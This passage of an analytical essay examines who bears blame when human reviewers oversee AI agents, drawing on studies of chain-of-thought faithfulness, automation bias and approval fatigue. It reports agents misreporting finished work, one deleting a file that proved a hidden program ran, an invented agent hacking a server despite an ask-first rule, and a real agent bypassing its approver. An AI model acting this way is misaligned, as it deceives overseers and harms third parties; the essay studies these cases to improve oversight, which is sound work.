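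The formula gives strange results for moral responsibility. Suppose the clinic's agent labels half of all bookings "duplicate" and half "genuine", and the clerk can overturn any label. If she always accepts the label, her score is 0. If she overturns 5% of the labels at random, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The final decisions still split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit and her score is about 0.29.

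Now suppose the agent gets 5% of its labels wrong, with the errors spread evenly between the two labels. In 1,000 bookings it makes 50 mistakes. The table shows what happens under five ways of reviewing the bookings.

| What the clerk does | Score | Wrong decisions per 1,000 (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 50 |
| Overturns 5% of labels at random | 0.29 | 95 |
| Overturns exactly the wrong labels | 0.29 | 0 |
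| Ignores the labels and tosses a coin | 1 | 500 |
| Overturns every label | 0 | 950 |

The clerk who vetoes at random nearly doubles the number of mistakes, yet she gets the same score as the clerk who corrects them all. This is because the formula compares a clerk's decisions only with the agent's labels, not with the truth. The clerk who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score without doing her job. The clerk who overturns everything does the most damage and gets 0, because we can predict every decision she makes by reversing the agent's label.

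A reviewer's motives can distort the score as well. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator whose preferences differ greatly from the designers' relies less on the machine, which tends to raise her score. A racist reviewer who overrides a fair admissions system could therefore score higher than a colleague who agrees with it for good reasons.

These results don't refute Douer and Meyer, because they present the score as a measure of causal responsibility. The rational operator they assume would not veto at random, but real reviewers might. Their companion paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), calculates "measured responsibility" from how people actually behave, as the average share of their unique contribution to the outcomes. Random vetoes would raise that figure too. The 2018 paper warns that people who contribute little to an advanced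 system may try to feel more involved by interfering more than necessary. A clinic that paid its clerk according to her score would encourage such interference.

A low score can still be a useful warning. If the clerk scores 0 month after month, the clinic should check whether she can influence anything. But the score alone cannot show whether she deserves blame. She would get 0 if she read every log carefully and the agent was always right, if the log was too poor for her to find the agent's mistakes, or if she never opened the log. The score depends only on what she decided, but blame also depends on what she could have found out by reading the log.

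## What an agent's working can and cannot show a reviewer

Whether the clerk could have found the 40 follow-ups depends on how reliable the agent's working is as evidence. Software automatically records some of it, such as the commands the agent sent and the files it changed. The agent's language model writes the rest, including the reasoning and the closing message to the user. A reviewer can trust some parts much more than others.

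### Reviewing the result and reviewing the route

A reviewer who looks only at the result may learn that something went wrong, but seldom whose fault it was. Suppose the agent's rule for spotting duplicates was good, and it cancelled the 40 follow-ups because a receptionist had typed the wrong code on all of them. The patient would lose her appointment whether the rule or the data was at fault. But a reviewer who read the working would see that the procedure was sound and the data was bad, so the receptionist and whoever trained her should answer the patient's questions.

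Luck can also hide fault, as it did when the fruit-fly agent reached an acceptable figure by a bad method. If the clinic's agent treats every repeat booking as a duplicate in a week when nobody has a follow-up, the calendar will look correct, even though the clinic has been as careless as in the week of the 40 cancellations. Someone who reads the agent's working might notice the error before a patient loses an appointment.

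Reviewing how an agent reached its results isn't always better than checking the results themselves. We trust thermometers because they give the right readings, though few of us could explain how they work. A long run of correct results is a good reason to rely on an agent too, but it has to be very long to rule out rare mistakes. If one batch in every hundred contained a needed follow-up, the clinic would have about a 5% chance of checking 300 batches and finding nothing wrong. Past results are also a poor guide once the cases change, for instance when the clinic takes on patients who need more frequent visits.

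### The case for giving reasons

Some philosophers think we need reasons as well as reliable results. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that organisations owe explanations to the people their decisions affect. A patient whose appointment disappeared wants to know why, and the agent's average error rate, however low, doesn't explain it.

In 2022 Kevin Baum and others argued that a person who must decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation can be properly responsible for her decision only if she has some idea of the reasons for the recommendation, above all when she disagrees with it. If the clerk suspects that a "duplicate" is a real appointment and has only the label to go on, she can either defer to the agent or overrule it blindly. She can judge better if the log gives the reason as "same patient, same doctor, within 14 days", because she can see at once that this is a bad reason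 to cancel a follow-up.

To answer for a harm, in Kiener's sense, is to justify what one did, which doesn't require tracing its causes. If the child's parents ask the lorry driver why he was driving at that speed, an account of what was going on in his brain would not be an answer. Likewise, the clinic's director can explain why she let the agent cancel appointments and what precautions she took without knowing what happened inside the model. Nobody can yet give a full technical explanation of a large language model, but that doesn't excuse her from answering.

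She does need some facts, though. If she tells the patient that the agent was told to leave follow-ups alone and that a clerk checked every batch, she should know whether the agent received that instruction and whether the clerk opened the log. An ordinary log of actions can usually settle such questions.

The agent can't answer in her place. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why a task matters, and correct him if he has misunderstood. Such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves next time. The agent's explanations of what it did may also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. The model had partly used a shortcut, resembling a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a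 number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the digit-carrying method taught in schools.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not be an accurate record of why the model did what it did, but 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI that Barez and colleagues examined relied on it as one.

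Barez and colleagues call such reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They split this into four requirements.

- *Causal relevance*: the steps matter. If we can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step was idle.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer really depends on the stated reasoning, which is not a rationalisation of something decided on other grounds.
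- *Completeness*: no critical factor is missing, although the text need not list every internal computation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The last requirement is odd for a reviewer looking for fault. If the agent cancelled the follow-ups because of a stupid inference, a faithful record should contain it. Barez and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they say soundness is not strictly required when the model itself reasons badly, though they also list it among the necessary conditions.

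Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

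Young repeated the test on 12 models whose internal settings are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better. This is much more encouraging than the earlier result, but it is hard to say how much has improved. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit or his standard of acknowledgement was looser. Classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

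How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for reviewers of agents that keep notes between sessions. If the clinic's agent had a note that it had classified similar bookings as duplicates last week, it might base its decision on that note without mentioning it in its reasoning.

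A reviewer who sees only the final answer has much less evidence than one who also sees the reasoning. Young's rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Under either explanation, a clinic that stores only the final answers loses most of the evidence.

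These tests may make reasoning look less faithful than it is in real work. Barez and colleagues mention this concern, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, but it may be unable to plan a complicated repair without writing the plan down. Deciding whether two bookings are duplicates is closer to copying a hinted answer, so the agent's written reasoning may be less faithful there.

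Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the reasoning omitted important parts of a model's decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared what eight models wrote when they reached opposite conclusions on the same factual question. After the researchers removed stock phrases, two pieces of reasoning with opposite conclusions were almost as similar as two with the same conclusion. The reasoning consisted mostly of the models' knowledge of the subject, which could have preceded either answer. A clerk might similarly find a correct summary of the patient's three bookings in the log, followed by a label that the summary doesn't support.

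OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, so we can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to conclude. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises Chen and colleagues as thinking that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. If the agent's reasoning includes "these may be follow-ups, but cancelling them completes the task", the clerk should refuse the batch, even if she can't be sure that this is why the agent chose to cancel them. If the reasoning looks innocent, she has learned much less. So a clerk who approves the batch after reading alarming reasoning is clearly to blame. If the reasoning looked innocent, she may have a partial excuse, depending on what else she could have checked.

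### Reports of work that the agent did not do

People who delegate long tasks often read only the agent's closing report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of these reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent reported that a change would ensure that a database's tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine was discarding every instruction it should have run.

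We can't infer that a third of the clinic's reports are wrong, because unsupported claims can be true and scheduling differs from programming. But the problem also occurs outside programming. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried over two weeks to make agents misbehave. The agents had access to email, files and chat. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted this. For example, some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

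Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked the same observer identical questions about the state of a job, first with only the agent's reports and the user's instructions, then with the full record of the run. The share of the information that the observer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower without the full record. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents set off a hidden program of the kind an attacker might plant. Their final reports mentioned a security problem in 13 of 62 trials, although the agents had expressed awareness of a risk somewhere in the record in 46 trials. Three of the 13 reports falsely denied that the program had run.

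When an agent makes a false report, there is often a simpler explanation than the lying we would suspect in an employee. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which a fault came back about once a second, whatever the agent did. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault fixed, each time after running a check that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. These reports were overconfident, but the agent wasn't concealing a fault it had seen persist.

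A person who relies on a false report may be to blame whether or not the report was a lie. A patient who gets a message that her appointment is confirmed can reasonably believe it, but a clinic that uses agents every day should know that such messages are unreliable, and it can't defend itself by saying that the agent reported no problems. The clinic can usually check, because the log often contains the evidence against a false report. Yang and colleagues built a program that compared each report with the record of the run to judge whether it was faithful. Its judgments largely matched those of human readers, scoring 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight.

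This works only if the agent can't alter the log. In the tests with the hidden program, one agent deleted the file that proved the program had run, and the researchers knew only because separate software recorded every change to the files. If the clinic's agent keeps its own log, the clerk is in effect reading another report by the agent.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A reviewer may be unable to tell where a failure began, even from an accurate log. Larger tasks often involve several agents, such as one to search the web, one to read files and one to coordinate the others. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They called a step a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. When a run contained several decisive errors,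 they counted the earliest.

Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours finding the decisive errors, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases. They had an advantage over the clerk because they already knew that every run had failed.

Language models were much worse at the task. They named the agent at fault correctly 53.5% of the time with the best method for that, which gave them the whole log at once. They found the exact step 14.2% of the time with the best method for that, which gave them the log one step at a time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and in the longest, of roughly 90 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the right step. These results are from 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better. The methods were more useful for finding patterns. In one system, all of them correctly identified the agent that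 most often made the decisive error. A developer may need only that pattern to decide which part of its product to fix, but the patient wants to know what went wrong in her own case.

Zhang and colleagues call the agent that made the decisive error "failure-responsible", but this is only causal responsibility. Counting the earliest error as the decisive one is also a convention. Suppose one agent fetches the clinic's bookings without noting what each visit is for, and a second labels them as duplicates without asking. Correcting either step would have saved the appointments, so the first agent is "failure-responsible" only because it acted first. More importantly, the search for the decisive error covers only steps in the log. If the clinic never told the agent that follow-ups may look alike, the clinic's mistake happened before the log began, and even a perfect search would trace the failure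 to an agent's step.

### The agent that would normally have asked

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. It includes an invented case in which the agent's working seems to explain everything.

Alice uses an AI agent from Company Y for everyday tasks. She has given it a link to a document with her personal and credit card details, stored by a cloud company, Z. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' documents. Some of those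 customers become victims of identity theft.

In its reasoning beforehand, the agent classified the hack as a high-impact action that it would normally have asked Alice about. But Alice was asleep, and the class might soon be full.

If a human assistant had written this, it would be close to a confession that he recognised the rule, understood that it applied, and broke it to get someone into a class. But the reasoning doesn't show that any of the people involved knew what was happening. Alice didn't know at midnight that her agent was about to break into a server, and neither did anyone at Company Y. We can't make them guilty of a knowing wrong by adding the agent's knowledge to theirs. IMDA describes a Singapore case in which faulty trading software produced absurd prices, and most of the judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach to blame seems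 right, but it gives little guidance when an agent makes a choice that no programmer considered, and IMDA's group regarded its application to AI agents as an open question.

The record is more useful as evidence of which precautions would have worked. The agent's stated reason for not asking was that Alice couldn't be reached, and her instruction didn't cover that situation, so adding "If you can't reach me, stop" might have worked. IMDA is therefore a little too quick to infer that the agent would probably have ignored a stricter instruction because it disregarded the one it had. But few people without technical training would think to tell an agent what to do when they can't be reached, so Alice is hardly to blame for leaving it out.

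It looks worse for Company Y. The rule about asking first was a sentence in a prompt, and the agent could decide that asking was impractical. Company Y could have built the assistant so that its software blocked such actions until Alice approved them, even while she was asleep. Approvers are sometimes unreachable in practice. IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent needed the head of engineering to authorise a change to a company's software, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed him. If Company Y knew of cases like this, or should have tested for them, its warning that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" is a weak defence.

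The model's developer may share the fault, because it could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and to refuse illegal acts, or told Company Y how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. A reviewer can't tell from the reasoning how much of the failure came from the model and how much from Company Y's design. The reviewer can learn least from it about the company whose browser tool correctly carried out the clicks the agent selected.

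All this assumes that the agent's reasoning is faithful, which IMDA's group doubted we can take for granted. Perhaps the agent would have hacked Z even if Alice had been awake. Company Y could test this by running the same task many times in a simulation, with Alice reachable in half the runs. If the agent attacks equally often either way, her being asleep was not the reason, and an instruction about what to do when she is asleep would not have helped.

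Suppose, finally, that the agent wrote its reasoning a few seconds before the attack. Nobody could have read it in time, so nobody is to blame for not reading it. But Company Y chose to let the agent go straight from reasoning to action. It could have used software to scan the reasoning and pause the agent whenever the agent described an action as high-impact and Alice had not approved that action. At worst, the pause would have made Alice miss out on a place in a class. Blocking the action itself would be safer, because the scan would catch only what the agent wrote down.

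The answer also changes if there were earlier warnings. If the agent had skipped asking on three previous nights, over smaller matters, and Company Y had stored the reasoning without reading it, someone could have read it in time to protect Z. Once Company Y has read the reasoning from the night of the attack, it knows that its agent may stop asking when the user is asleep. If it changes nothing, it will be to blame for the next attack, even if nobody could have read the agent's reasoning on the night it happens.

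## How human review fails in practice

A complete and accurate log doesn't help if the reviewer approves the agent's work without using it. Studies of doctors, programmers and officials suggest that this is common. Whether the reviewer is to blame depends partly on why she didn't use the log. She may have been careless, or her employer may have given her a job that hardly anyone could do well.

### Deferring to the machine

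Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines the problem in pathology, describes a strict test for errors of commission. Researchers count only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

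It also cites a meta-analysis of studies on medical tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms, in which wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would misjudge 20 cases in 100 without advice, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

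The product was fictitious, and real products may not be wrong 12 times in 40, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes at work. But reviewers may also be less suspicious of an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and the clinic's agent could be right hundreds of times before its first serious error.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, but wrong advice made them worse than no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A plausible reason in the log could therefore make the clerk more likely to approve a bad batch. Language models seem to pose the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial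 intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a model gave them wrong advice.

The radiologists had the mammograms, so they can't say they lacked the evidence. But when most trained people make the same mistake under the same conditions, they probably aren't all unusually careless. A hospital that knows this and doesn't change those conditions is a better target for blame.

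### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence about how people review AI agents, because they often ask permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

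To test whether people notice harmful commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

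The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with its automated check. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

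Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This omission is serious because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

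Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions this way. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to deal with. The survey can't establish whether that is the reason, but it suggests that warning people about the risks is not enough to make them careful. Knowing about such incidents also affects blame, because a developer who has heard of them can't easily claim she didn't know what might happen.

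In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. So a clerk who has approved 100 batches hasn't necessarily agreed to whatever the agent does next.

A company that develops agents can hardly defend itself by saying that the user clicked "approve" if it knows that its permission requests catch about one dangerous command in seven.

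### Fading attention

Reviewers' attention declines within a single session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Reviewers' scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

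Yu and colleagues think the reviewers became less careful, though they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more code while inspecting it as closely as before. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, since a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but we would also expect this if only the agents had improved.

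If the clerk did become less careful, she probably never decided to and may not have noticed, so it is difficult to say when she did something wrong. The clinic is better placed to notice. It could rotate the job or have someone recheck long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

### Too much work and too little time

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. But the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer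 roughly doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that AI software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer handled more changes but still commented on about three a month. The increase was mostly in approvals without comment, which about doubled.

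The consequences are less clear. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after adding AI-written code to a project, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix to it than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that these measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the earlier review may also have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught.

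If a serious error gets through, it would be unfair to blame only the person who approved it. An executive who doubles output has a duty to ask who will check it. Here the target counted finished changes, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of human review.

Reviewers sometimes have very little time for each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims for treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

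Evidence about moderate time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. But no doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the signatures added no medical judgement. The doctors knew they weren't reading the files, so it is hard to excuse them on the grounds of automation bias. The managers who designed the process also knew, or should have known, that the files weren't being read.

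### When refusing is not a real choice

A reviewer may notice a problem but be unable to do much about it. In 2024 ProPublica reported that Cigna had threatened to fire one of its doctors for reviewing cases too slowly. Cigna said that it expects thorough and independent reviews, but if the doctor's account is right, it punished the doctor for being thorough.

People also rarely refuse when refusing achieves nothing. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants supervised a delivery drone in trouble and could reject every action the software offered. They rejected them all in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so couldn't save the drone. If the clinic's agent resubmits every batch the clerk refuses, she will probably stop refusing. A low refusal rate would then reflect how the software works more than her judgement.

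### Rules that require human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around these restrictions by having an official rubber-stamp the results. Fourteen emphasise that officials may use their own discretion. The remaining seven demand "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

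Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't do what these policies ask. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were right three times as often as they were. American judges often override software that estimates a defendant's risk, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the software recommended releasing. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions.

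Green's second objection is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics complained, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion". In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

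He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval. This puts the burden on leaders, who can still decide against the system.

Green's first objection is weaker where a reviewer can check a fact. The clerk may be able to look up whether a doctor asked to see a patient again, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. She needs access to something the agent missed and enough time to look at it, but she doesn't need to be better than the agent at classifying bookings in general.

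Green's second objection, that oversight policies shift responsibility from leaders to frontline staff, applies even if review works fairly well. These policies can shift blame, meaning whom people accuse and punish. But an official's failure to catch an error doesn't excuse the leader who bought a faulty system.

Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said the software hadn't failed, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But by the chief's account, the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief also shouldn't have given his officers a tool he knew was almost always wrong.

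### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Elish argues that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest person.

Many people apply the term to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had repeatedly looked at her phone instead, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it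 less severe.

The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked whether its safety drivers were paying attention, although it had the means to do so.

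In 2019 prosecutors said they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case fits only half of Elish's description. Vasquez was the only person convicted in court, but she had control when it mattered. She was at fault because she had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road. However, Uber had asked one person to sit for hours in a car that rarely needed her, although attention predictably fades in such a job. It had also removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Its managers had plenty of time to make these choices, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds to act. Even if her sentence was exactly right, the outcome was unfair because nobody at Uber faced a comparable penalty.

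If the clerk's log didn't distinguish follow-ups from duplicates, she is closer than Vasquez to a pure moral crumple zone, because paying attention would have helped Vasquez but not her.

### Judging reviewers by procedure or by results

The strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Making reviewers explain their decisions might therefore reduce it. But the clinic would have to choose whether to judge the clerk by how she reviewed a batch or by whether the batch turned out to be right.

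In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that being accountable often fails to make people think harder. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. Accountability works best when people know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. The clerk's situation is worse if she answers only to a manager who obviously wants the batches approved quickly.

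Later experiments make judging by results look better. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and others reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters judged by their accuracy did better than those judged by their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

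Unlike forecasters in a tournament, the clerk usually doesn't learn whether she was right, because a patient who misses a follow-up may not relapse for months, if at all. If the clinic punished her only after a relapse, she would learn little, and her punishment would depend mostly on luck. But judging her only by whether she followed procedure encourages empty compliance, such as leaving the log open for ten minutes while she does something else.

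The clinic could partly avoid both problems by planting mistakes. Airports do this to security screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The clinic could put a few appointments it knows are needed into the agent's list of duplicates, check whether the clerk finds them, and restore any she misses. She would get quick feedback, and the clinic would learn whether anyone could find such mistakes from the log. If nobody could, the clinic would have to stop relying on her approval.

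### When review works

Green himself mentions a case where review worked. The child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score the risk to a child when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period in which a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information, including what the caller had said, that could make a wrong score look suspicious.

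Expertise also helps, but not enough. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to be right when the suggestion was wrong. Green also cites research in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The clerk could look at a patient's record and decide whether the patient needs an appointment before seeing the agent's label. Doing this for every booking would take most of the time the agent saves, so the clinic might reserve it for patients in follow-up care.

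The type of material under review also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to carry out an action, but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because it is bad, but the figure suggests that people are still willing to disagree with an agent. A plan describes the work as a whole, so users can compare it with what they wanted more easily than they can one command among hundreds.

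Even reviewing actions one at a time can work better than relying on rules that users write for the agent. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Individual review and review by an AI model each blocked more actions that exceeded the agent's authority than user-written rules did. This is only weak support for human review, because a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

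The clinic could make the clerk's job much more like that of the staff in Allegheny County. It could show her why each doctor wanted to see the patient again, send her only the cancellations that might affect someone's care, and let her refuse a batch without justifying herself to a hurried manager. If she then approved the cancellation of 40 needed follow-ups without looking, she would have little excuse.

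## Setting the agent's terms in advance when single steps cannot be reviewed

The clerk's job is manageable if the clinic can pick out the few cancellations that might affect someone's care. Some agents do work that nobody can sort this way, because each step looks trivial and the harm comes from many steps together. Baum and colleagues describe a secretary agent that manages professional correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, turns down unimportant requests and refers the rest to her. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she took a minute to approve each of 40 items, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour on the work she wanted to hand over.

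She could check weekly totals instead. Suppose the agent refused 60 of 200 meeting requests, which sounds reasonable for a busy person, but that these included 15 of the 20 requests from students who wanted supervision and only 45 of the other 180. It had a good reason each time it refused a student, since students tend to ask at short notice, when a collaborator or a journalist already has the slot. She could find the pattern by splitting the figures by sender, but she would probably think to do that only if she had already decided that students have a special claim on her time. By the time she saw the totals, the students it refused would also have gone a week without supervision.

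Baum and colleagues therefore want her to settle such questions before the agent starts. They call this anticipatory oversight, as opposed to reactive oversight, which responds to what the agent does. She needs both, because the terms she sets in advance include the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her.

### Tracking and tracing

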